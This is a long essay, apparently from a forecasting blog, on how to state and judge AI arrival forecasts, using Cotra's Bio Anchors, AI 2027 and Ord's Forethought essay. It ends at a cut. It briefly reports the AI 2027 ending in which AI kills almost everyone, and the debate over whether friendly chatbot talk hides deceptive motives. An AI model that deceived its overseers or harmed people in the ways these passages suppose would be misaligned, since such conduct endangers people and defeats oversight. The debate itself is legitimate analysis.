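Adding entropy to a forecast can also make it earlier. A commenter on the dialogue points out that moving some of the probability Cotra put around 2050 to earlier years would have this effect. Suppose a forecast gives 1% to each year from 2027 to 2046 and 8% to each year from 2047 to 2056. Its entropy is 4.2 bits and its median is in the autumn of 2050. Giving all 30 years equal weight raises the entropy to 4.9 bits and moves the median to the end of 2041.

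### What doubt should add

Yudkowsky invited readers to find the flaw, and the comments contain some good answers. One reader says that a probability distribution already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, so remembering that they might be wrong should not change it. If the forecaster discovers an actual mistake, the forecast should move back towards what they believed before the mistake, which may be an earlier or later date.

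Another reply addresses the more common worry that the forecaster has not thought of the right explanation at all. The forecaster can ask what the missing possibilities probably have in common, then account for it by adding specific hypotheses, each with its own dates, which widen or shift the distribution. Adding entropy for its own sake would throw away information without identifying what might have gone wrong.

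The same amount of doubt can widen a forecast while moving its median either later or earlier, depending on what the forecaster would believe if the original reasoning failed. Suppose Narrow accepts a 20% chance that the reasoning behind the forecast is worthless. If Narrow would then adopt Even's distribution, the combined forecast has its median in the summer of 2031, about seven months later than before, and its 80% interval ends some time after 2066 instead of in 2036. Narrow might instead conclude that the forecast missed how much AI is speeding up AI research, and assign a 90% chance to arrival by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance to arrival in the three years after that. The combined median is then June 2030, about six months earlier than in the original forecast, and the 80% interval starts in the autumn of 2027 instead of at the end of 2028.

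In 2021 Yudkowsky thought the possibilities missing from Cotra's forecast mostly made its date too late. Researchers look for the route to a result that takes the fewest resources, so over 30 years they would probably find more efficient routes than anyone could describe in 2021. Yudkowsky also moved his own estimates somewhat later, because events had tended to take longer than expected. Each correction addresses a specific kind of error whose direction is known, and neither follows from doubt in general.

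As far as anyone can tell before AGI arrives, Cotra's forecast was too late. Its intervals were wide, but Astral Codex Ten reports that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast of 2026. The largest error was in one input, the rate at which better methods make the same computing power go further. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%. Smaller errors happened to be in the same direction. The effective computing power available for training AI grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to about 230-fold over five years. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later model by Davidson, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

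Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of ranges. Ranges would rightly have widened the forecast, but a range centred on 30% would have added late dates as well as early ones. Recognising that 30% was too low required some knowledge of AI research. Hobbhahn correctly guessed that it was too low, with two more years of data. Yudkowsky was also right about the direction, but not about the reason, because the new kind of AI predicted in the dialogue to overtake existing methods had not appeared by early 2026.

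Humbali also suggests moving towards what other people think. Yudkowsky asks which people, and Humbali's answer amounts to "the people I hang out with". The dialogue cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that AI forecasts always put powerful AI 30 years in the future. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, checked a collection of published predictions and found a median of about 35 years for those made since 1994. If forecasts did cluster around 30 years, a 30-year median may have felt modest only because it was customary, which it no longer is. Forethought cites a chart in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Someone with a fixed 20-year estimate who tried to be humble by moving towards that average would have had to move later at the start of that period and earlier at the end.

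### Ord's argument from disagreement

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord bases the case for wide distributions on lasting disagreement among very well-informed people, rather than on entropy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The people who disagree come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Ord argues that anyone who makes a narrow forecast leaves very little chance that some of their peers see the matter more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time".

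Ord's own distribution has its median in 2038 and gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in the first five years. Ord also thinks that simply mixing the 2023 distributions of Erdil, Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo would be a reasonable approach.

Unlike Humbali, Ord asks people to add specific forecasts that others have reasons for, so the direction in which a person's forecast shifts depends on where it starts. Adding the others' views would make Erdil's forecast earlier and Kokotajlo's later.

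### Are the experts peers?

"Half the time" is right for two people with equal evidence and equal judgement. The experts may not be equals in this sense. Yudkowsky's character in the dialogue denies that they are, telling Humbali that "your existence alone is not an argument unto me", and says he saw the importance of AGI many years before most of the people who now disagree with him. That is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but not much evidence of good judgement about when it will arrive.

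The recent record gives some reason to trust the early camp more. Cotra's forecast was too late, and Ord notes that many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. But he also notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier, bringing them closer together, as one would expect if both had been partly right. It seems fair to give the two camps unequal weights but hard to defend giving either a weight near zero, and that is enough to support Ord's conclusion.

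Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different milestones, so some of the disagreement may not be about dates. A mixture of their forecasts would be wide partly because it combined dates for different events.

### Are their errors independent?

This matters more than it seems to, because independent experts can justify a narrower distribution than any of them holds. Suppose Narrow and Wide both started with Even's view and then studied entirely separate evidence. To combine what they learned, multiply their probabilities for each period, divide by Even's, and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

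combined probability ∝ Narrow × Wide / Even

This gives 13% to 2027–28, 71% to 2029–31 and 14% to 2032–36, for a total of 98% by the end of 2036, compared with Narrow's 90%. Narrow and Wide both give the coming decade much more probability than Even does, and if Wide reached this view independently, Narrow should become more confident. An equal mixture of Narrow and Wide would instead give 72.5% by that date.

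Experts' forecasts should be combined as a mixture when the experts hold rival theories and we do not know which is sound, and multiplied when each expert has a separate piece of the evidence. AI forecasters are much closer to the first case, because they read the same papers, watch the same systems and borrow one another's models. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten traces Cotra's estimate of the gains from better methods mainly to one paper on image recognition. Treating their forecasts as independent evidence would have doubled the weight of one mistake.

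Shared errors support Ord's refusal to narrow the distribution, but they also mean that a mixture of experts' distributions can be too narrow. If all the experts have made the same mistake, their distributions may all give little probability to the true date, and mixing them doesn't help. A mixture can also be too wide. If an expert has already widened a forecast to allow for the others' views, mixing those views in again counts the same doubt twice.

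### What mixing keeps and what it loses

An equal mixture of Narrow, Wide and Even has its median in the middle of 2036. It gives 28% to 2029–31, compared with 60% in Narrow. If that 60% was based on good evidence, perhaps from work at a leading AI company, the mixture loses most of that information. A mixture can never contain more information than the average of its component forecasts, and this one contains 0.9 bits relative to Even, compared with an average of 1.4 bits for the three forecasts.

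In return, an equal mixture of three forecasts always gives the actual outcome at least a third of the highest probability that any of them gave it. Someone who picked Narrow could do far worse, because Narrow gives 2% to "later or never", while Even gives it 60% and the mixture 26%.

This is a good trade-off for people who cannot judge the experts' reasons, which probably includes most of Ord's readers. People who can judge those reasons should reduce the weight of forecasts that rest on an input now known to be wrong before mixing them with the others. Cotra's 2020 distribution would lose most of its weight, even though anyone would count Cotra as a peer.

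The mixture should also include new forecasts as they appear. In March 2026 Ord gave about a 10% chance to the first three years. The AI Futures Project's November forecast put far more probability on early dates, though for a less demanding milestone. Anyone making Ord's argument at the end of 2026 would have to include that forecast and give more probability to early dates. Most of the probability on late dates would remain. Even an equal mixture of Ord's distribution with one that ended in 2036 would keep half of the probability that Ord gave to later dates.

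## Stating the forecast as one date, an interval or a full curve

Most people who are told about a forecaster's distribution will take in only one or two numbers. The table shows five ways of stating Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast of when AI will match top human experts. Most of the figures come from Ord's essay for Forethought.

| Form | Kokotajlo's forecast | What the listener cannot recover |
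|---|---|---|
| Most likely year (mode) | 2028 | The 73% chance that it has not arrived by then |
| Median | End of 2030 | How far the dates spread on either side |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 | Which dates inside the interval are likelier |
| Cumulative probabilities | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 | The timing between those dates and after the last one |
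| Full curve | A peak in 2028 and a long tail of later dates | Nothing, if the listener can read it |

The interval leaves out how the probability is distributed within it. Someone who heard only "2027 to 2050" and spread the 80% evenly across those years would put the median around 2039, about eight years later than the forecast's actual median.

Kokotajlo no longer holds this forecast. By April 2026 his median date was about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

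### Why the most likely year comes before the median

Kokotajlo's distribution rises steeply on the early side and has a long tail on the late side, because arrival cannot come before today but could come decades later than expected.

Suppose a milestone needs two more steps, each of which takes a year if it isn't delayed. Each step has a 40% chance of a delay, which adds from one to ten whole years with equal probability. The most likely total is two years, because there is a 36% chance that neither step is delayed and every other total is much less likely. But the median is five years, and there is a 21% chance of waiting more than ten. No early finish can offset the delays, because each step takes at least a year.

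The late tail can also come from a forecaster's doubt about their whole view of AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that his main reason for putting probability on dates after 2045 is that he could be fundamentally wrong about everything. He also wants to leave room for the view of smart people who expect AI to develop like a normal technology.

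A skewed forecast is hard to write as a story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project imagines that every month has a 3% chance of some wild event. The most likely version of each month is then uneventful, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step produces a story in which nothing surprising happens. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from the publication of *AI 2027* to the end of 2027 would be 63%. A war or a new law can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up, so a story without surprises tends to have AI arrive too early. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more surprises.

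### The misreporting of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, it kills almost everyone in 2030. When work on the first draft began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely year (the mode).

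Alexander explained this at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least as quickly. *AI 2027* expressed uncertainty in several places, but did not state plainly that 2027 was the mode, with somewhat later medians, until an addition on 22 November 2025.

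That month Kokotajlo had written on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that the forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a retraction and described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry at having been misled. Marcus was roughly right that Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But Marcus also declared that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, and two months later Kokotajlo's distribution still put a 28% probability on AGI arriving in that term.

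On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old "most likely year" of 2027 with the model's new dates, the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and reported a delay of about three years. TechCentral.ie gave much the same dates that month.

The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January 2026, which also named *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. The old figure was a mode, while the new one was the date the model gives when run once with every input at its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The new figure also used Lifland's inputs, which the website displayed by default and the newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's. The site had named Lifland beside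 the graphs, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

Comparing like with like gives these changes in the forecasts for AGI, if a bare year means the middle of that year:

| Measure | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 (Kokotajlo) | 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

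The three-year delay reported in *The Independent* is reasonable because it falls between the two authors' actual shifts, but it came from a bad comparison. Readers who compared the dates for superintelligence, 2027 and 2034, would have inferred a seven-year delay.

The group called the comparison of modes with medians "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. That admission is fair, since the most famous number from 2025 was a mode and the most visible number on the new website was a median.

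Some critics blame the title *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky (2025), in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, said that choosing it meant giving up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. The group had chosen the name after a survey, and in hindsight Kokotajlo thinks only his third choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better. Another critic suggested that a title like "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore.

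One of the scenario's authors defends using the mode, provided that it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and that the authors say openly that they are using it. The year 2027 probably met the first condition. The second is harder to meet when the year is in the title, because far more people see a title than read any explanation of it. Lifland told AXRP that the name drew more attention to the date than the group had expected, although he was glad that many readers came to believe AI could arrive quickly.

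### Intervals and probability words

In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The first statement sets a deadline in 2023, so critics could have challenged it from 2024, while the second is still open at the end of 2026. Quoting only the first makes Vinge look more precise than he was.

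The interval is incomplete too, because Vinge gave no probability for "surprised". An arrival in 2035 would be a bad miss if he meant a 5% chance of a date outside the interval, but a fairly ordinary one if he meant 30%.

People disagree widely about what such words mean, even when they wrote them together. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that a 1951 intelligence estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

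Defining the words in advance only partly fixes this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a key to its terms, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that readers in 24 countries took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers stood beside the words. A forecaster who calls AI's arrival before 2030 "unlikely" should therefore add the percentage each time.

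The problem with numerical ranges is that listeners have to guess how the probability is spread inside them. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others assume the middle values are more likely. The second reading was more common among people who were good with numbers, and when the range came with a best estimate. It is the better guess for most quantities, but both readings are wrong for Kokotajlo's interval, because most of the probability is near the early end. In the study, a simple graph made people's interpretations more alike.

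### Ord's case for the curve

Ord thinks no single number summarizes a distribution like Kokotajlo's well. The mode is its only real feature, and arrival by that date is unlikely. The median was about four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone to take "four years" to mean "between three and five years". Kokotajlo gave only about a 22% chance of arrival in that window, from January 2029 to January 2031.

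Naming a single year also exposes a forecaster to public embarrassment. In the essay for Forethought, Ord writes that most people treat the year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", whatever statistic the forecaster meant by it. If the year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with them. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

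Single numbers can even make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another answers that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord's own distribution supports both statements, as does Wide's, which gives 15% to the next two years and 20% to the decade from 2037.

One objection to publishing a full curve is that few people can use it. A reader of Ord's essay estimated that explaining a distribution to most of his friends would take an hour. Even those who look at the graph may misread it. In *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) showed participants several kinds of graph and asked for the best estimate. Participants tended to pick the peak of a curve unless the graph marked the mean. A reader who does this with Kokotajlo's curve reduces it to a single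 year, 2028, which is the mistake the curve was supposed to prevent.

Some shorter forms keep more information than a single date does. Another reader suggested giving three dates, by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. American universities similarly publish the range covering the middle half of their students' test scores. For Narrow, the dates would be autumn 2029, the end of 2030 and spring 2033. For Wide, they would be mid-2030, late 2035 and the end of 2046. The medians alone don't show that the 25% dates are less than a year apart while the 75% dates are almost fourteen years apart. The reader with the napkin doubted that most people could follow even three numbers. For them, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think arrival before 2040 is probable.

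Probabilities for periods that the listener already cares about seem better still. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A listener can follow this without knowing statistics, and the last figure makes the tail hard to forget. But the forecaster chooses the periods, and could choose them to make the forecast sound alarming or reassuring.

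Whatever form a forecast takes, readers also need to know whether it is a model's output or the modeler's own view, because the two can differ. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 Halstead's model gave about a 70% chance of reaching the slightly easier Automated Coder milestone by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60% because 70% felt too confident.

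### Giving a range of probabilities

Every form so far assumes that the forecaster has one distribution to report, which some people think is already too precise. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10–20%, and Amodei puts it at 10–25%. Hinton adds that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Ranges like these leave open which probability is right, unlike an 80% interval, which comes from a single distribution.

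An imprecise forecast gives a set of probability distributions instead of one, and one critic of the AI Futures Project's models recommends this approach for timelines. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether the median wait should be 40 years or 50, and either has no reason to prefer one or has reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. The critic would have the forecaster keep every median from 40 to 50 years and report all the resulting distributions. The forecaster can still rule out some medians. The critic thinks AI is advancing fast enough to reject a median of 2060 in favour of 2030, even without a formula for making that judgment.

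A set of this kind shows how unsure an analyst is about which forecast to trust, which a single wide distribution hides. One analyst might give a 37% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 after years of careful work, while another might get the same 37% by averaging Narrow, Wide and Even without knowing which of them is right. A set would show the second analyst's position as anything from 5% to 70%.

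A defender of the models agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs precisely, but thought that exact figures still make the reasoning behind a forecast easier to inspect. There is also a problem with grading. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2031, Narrow's 70% earns a penalty of 0.09 and Even's 5% earns 0.90. The grader has to decide what the set as a whole earns:

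- Using the best penalty in the set rewards the forecaster for adding more distributions, and a range of 0% to 100% would never lose anything.
- Using the worst penalty, 0.90, punishes the forecaster for admitting doubt. A plain 37% would have earned 0.40.
- Using the average of the three penalties gives 0.47, so the plain 37% does better again. It would also have done better if the milestone had not arrived.

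Some scoring rules for a single probability give forecasters their best expected score only if they state what they really believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no rule that produces a single number can do this for imprecise forecasts. They found a rule that can, which compares forecasts on one number first and uses further numbers to break ties, but it requires an assumption about how the forecaster makes decisions.

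Forecasters who want to admit imprecision and still be graded can publish both a single distribution and a range for its median. Wide could submit a distribution with a median in late 2035 for grading, and add that equally careful reasoning might have put the median anywhere from 2032 to 2042. Only the distribution would be graded, and listeners would learn from the range how little weight to put on the exact year.

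## Whether a wide forecast can be refuted

Even when a forecaster publishes the full curve, a critic can say that no date could ever prove it wrong. Wide gives some probability to arrival in 2028, in 2060 and never. Written as an argument, the objection is:

1. A useful forecast must be able to fail.
2. A wide distribution gives some probability to every outcome.
3. So no outcome can refute it.
4. A wide distribution is therefore not a useful forecast.

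The second line is true of Wide, but also of Narrow, who leaves 2% for "later or never". If the argument worked, it would rule out nearly every forecast stated as a probability, including tomorrow's chance of rain. The problem is that "fail" has two meanings. An outcome can contradict a forecast or merely count against it, and a probabilistic forecast can usually fail only in the second way. So it makes more sense to ask how heavily an outcome could count against Wide.

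Being easy to refute doesn't make a forecast good. "AGI will arrive on 3 March 2031" is about as refutable as a forecast can be, but it would be a poor basis for planning.

### Popper's rule for improbable outcomes

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous as the mark of science, addressed this difficulty in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The statement that a coin lands heads half the time is not falsifiable, because no run of tosses would contradict it. Even a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, though this is extremely unlikely. Popper could not ignore the problem, because physics was full of statements about probability.

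His answer was that, as a rule of method, scientists should agree to treat extremely improbable results as if they were impossible under the theory, and reject the theory when they can reproduce such results. Significance tests in statistics use a similar idea.

Suppose we reject a timeline forecast if the milestone arrives so early, or fails to arrive for so long, that the forecaster gave this a probability of 5% or less. Even would fail if the milestone arrived by the end of 2031. Narrow would fail if it arrived by the end of 2027 or had still not arrived at the end of 2046. Wide would fail only if it arrived by the end of August 2027. If Wide puts 11% on "never", no delay could refute it, because its probability of non-arrival always stays above 5%. The critic is nearly right about Wide under this rule.

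But the verdict depends on how we group the outcomes. Wide gives only 2% to 2040, so if we judged it by single years, we would reject it if the milestone arrived then, even though 2040 is not far from its median. When a forecast spreads probability over many years, every year is improbable. To decide which years should count against the forecast, we have to check whether another forecast gave them a higher probability.

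### Losing to a rival

Bayesian statisticians compare two theories by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one theory divided by its probability under the other. They multiply the earlier odds between the theories by this ratio to get the new odds.

For each period, the table shows the probability given by the most successful of the three forecasters, divided by the probability each forecaster gave. A 1 means that nobody did better.

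| Arrival in | Narrow | Wide | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2029–31 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 2032–36 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2037–46 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2047–66 | 6.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Later or never | 30 | 4 | 1 |

In three of the six rows, Wide gives the outcome a lower probability than at least one other forecast does, so some outcomes would count against it. If a listener thought Narrow and Wide equally credible and the milestone then arrived in 2030, the odds would become 3 to 1 for Narrow, and the listener's confidence in Narrow would rise from 50% to 75%.

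Few people would call a 4 to 1 loss a refutation, and Wide cannot lose by more than that here. Narrow could lose by 30 to 1 and Even by 20 to 1. Wide gives every row at least 10%, and no rival can give a row more than 100%, so no rival could beat Wide by more than 10 to 1 on these periods. The objection is partly right, because a single arrival date cannot count very heavily against a forecast as spread out as Wide's.

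### One theory or a pair

In a forum argument about predictions of AI catastrophe, an *AI 2027* co-author said that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so a theory cannot be falsifiable by itself. On this view, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it predicts the same observations as some rival. The rival is then equally unfalsifiable, so it is a mistake to hold this against only one of them.

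A critic replied with the example of two opposing theories, that Jesus will come again and that he will not. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the second theory and confirm the first, but a day without his return would refute neither. So one of two opposing theories can be refutable while the other is not.

The *AI 2027* author answered that anyone who expects a return must give some probability to its happening tomorrow. Each uneventful day is therefore slight evidence against the theory, and how fast that evidence adds up depends on how the probability is spread over dates. Someone who gives each year a 1% chance of a return, if none has happened so far, gives a 37% chance to a century without one. A rival who says "never" gives that century a 100% chance, so a century without a return favors the rival by 2.7 to 1. If a believer names no rate at all, the wait does not count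 against the belief, however long it lasts.

The two also defined "falsifiable" differently. The critic used the ordinary definition, which requires that some observation could logically contradict the theory. The author objected that this would make mainstream cosmology unfalsifiable, since it allows a tiny chance that random particles form an observer having any possible experience. The critic seems right about the word's usual meaning, but the author's approach is more useful for testing forecasts because it still works when no outcome is strictly impossible.

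Mathematical work on testing experts gives another reason to compare forecasters. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes the usual setting, in which Alice sees Bob's forecasts and the outcomes, and wants to learn whether Bob knows anything. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a perfectly informed Bob would probably pass Alice's test, then an ignorant Bob can invent partly random forecasts that will probably pass it too, whatever happens. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts an earlier result by Foster and Vohra, that a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather can become perfectly calibrated by using random forecasts. The 2013 paper gives a test that avoids the problem for one class of processes, but only with unlimited data.

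Testing is more promising when there are several experts. Feinberg and Stewart designed a test that checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts that the experts give. An informed expert is certain to pass, whatever the others do. If an informed expert takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) argues that someone who rejects a forecaster's model probably has an alternative in mind, perhaps an untested one. It proposes ranking two forecasters instead of passing or failing one.

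These results concern long series of forecasts, such as daily weather forecasts, whereas the milestone will arrive at most once. They still weaken the demand that Wide be refutable without comparison to other forecasters, because even a weather forecaster with years of records can't fully meet it.

### Three complaints about AI forecasts

People who call AI forecasts unfalsifiable may be complaining that a forecast has no date, that it predicts nothing that would happen before the final event, or that it spreads probability over too many dates. Only the last complaint is about wide distributions.

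In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treats "AGI eventually" as one of the rare predictable facts about the future, and its timing as close to unpredictable. He says people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. This could well be true, and a defender of the idea gives a good example from physics. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour.

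The example works because we know the half-life, which gives a probability for every minute. "AGI eventually" gives no probability for any date, so no delay counts against it. Wide's forecast does give probabilities, and if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2036, Wide has lost to Even by 2 to 1. So anyone who dislikes undated predictions has a reason to prefer wide distributions.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors argue that a theory of how AI training works should also predict something about systems that come before superintelligence, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it does not. They do not expect direct evidence from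 a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly chatbots. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is very little evidence about a chatbot's motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

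If generous and murderous coworkers were equally likely to bring cookies, the cookies would not help us tell them apart, and we would have to rely on what we already knew about coworkers. We have enough experience of coworkers to know that hardly any are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so the same reasoning leaves much more room for disagreement about it.

In a related reply, the *AI 2027* author said that theories of catastrophe and their rivals may predict the same things until it is too late. That would be unfortunate, but it would not make catastrophe less likely. Another participant pointed out that a prediction about how things will end usually implies something about what will happen before then. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can generally say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Both points seem logically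 right, and together they limit how confident anyone should be.

 

Neither point counts against a wide timeline in particular. Erdil has published a timeline distribution himself. Early events can test such a forecast only if the forecaster links it to them.

One forum critic complains that practically everyone has a "probabilistic getout". If AGI has not arrived by 2034, someone who gave it any probability from 10% to 90% of arriving by 2033 can still say the probability was right. The critic accepts this excuse from FiveThirtyEight, a former election-forecasting site, because outsiders could inspect its methods and polls and compare them with the actual votes. Outsiders can't check a personal hunch about AGI in this way.

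Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies the complaint to probabilities of AI catastrophe, raising the question of what outcome would show that a 30% chance was wrong. It contrasts these probabilities with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. The next year's records could have shown Graunt was wrong.

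A single outcome would not show that a forecast of a 30% chance of rain was wrong. Cosmos Institute accepts this, and says that we trust good forecasters because they have made hundreds of forecasts that we can check. We have no such record for human extinction. This is less of a problem for forecasts of when AI will arrive, partly because people will probably still be around to compare them with the outcome.

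A wide forecast also protects the forecaster less than it seems to. Suppose one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2034 and another gives it 90%. If 2034 begins without AGI, the first will have assigned nine times as much probability to the actual outcome as the second, however either of them explains the result. The critic's point about inspection is stronger, but the remedy is to publish the reasoning behind a forecast, and a narrower distribution would not make that reasoning easier to inspect.

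### Bio Anchors as a test case

Ajeya Cotra did publish the reasoning. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a very wide distribution, and there are now several years of data to compare it with. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six hypotheses based on biology. One starts from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and has a middle estimate of about 10²⁸ operations. Another starts from the computation done by animals over the whole of evolution, and is many powers of ten higher. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³.
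2. Give each hypothesis a weight. According to Epoch AI, the hypotheses shared 90%, and the other 10% allowed for all of them being much too low.
3. Project how fast better methods will reduce the requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend.
4. For each year, work out the probability that a developer could afford the training.

The estimated probability that the training would be affordable was about 10% by 2031, 50% by the early 2050s and 78% by 2100. The AI itself might come a little later. The 80% interval starts around 2031 and extends beyond 2100.

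People often remember only the median of a wide forecast. One defender of such forecasts compares the median to the life expectancy of a 52-year-old American woman in 1990, who could expect to live until about 2020. About 5% of these women had died by 2005, and nobody would say the actuaries had predicted that each of them would die in 2020.

Yudkowsky thought the width made matters worse. In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy says that the report has wide intervals on both sides of its median. Yudkowsky replies that doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several ways doesn't help, although with enough bets "one of them may be right by coincidence". He objects that the width keeps a bad method from failing openly, whereas the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive around 2010 clearly failed.

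### What the data refuted

Although we can't yet compare Cotra's distribution with the date AGI arrives, its inputs have been tested against measurements. According to the February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Of the actual growth, higher spending, cheaper computing and longer training runs together contributed a factor of about 3.6 a year, and better methods contributed another factor of 3.0. Cotra estimated spending and prices closely, but left out the longer training runs and greatly underestimated the gains from better methods.

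A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. The retrospective puts the distance AI had to cover at about twelve powers of ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year, each power of ten takes 1.8 years, so covering the whole distance from 2020 would take about 22 years, until about 2042. At 10.7-fold, it would take less than 12 years, until about 2032. These dates are close to those from Davidson's later model, which gives 2043, or 2030 with Crox's corrected inputs. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow as spending reached economic limits and little room remained to improve methods.

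The measured rate of 200% a year means that the computation needed for a fixed result halves about every seven and a half months. Cotra had started from a figure closer to this than the ones she used. Her main source found that the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no AI has yet achieved. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and expected many readers to want to change it.

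So observation refuted an important part of a very wide forecast within about five years, long before its median date. This was possible because Cotra had stated her inputs as numbers that others could measure. If she had published only the final curve, critics could not yet have tested it.

### Wide, and arguably too narrow

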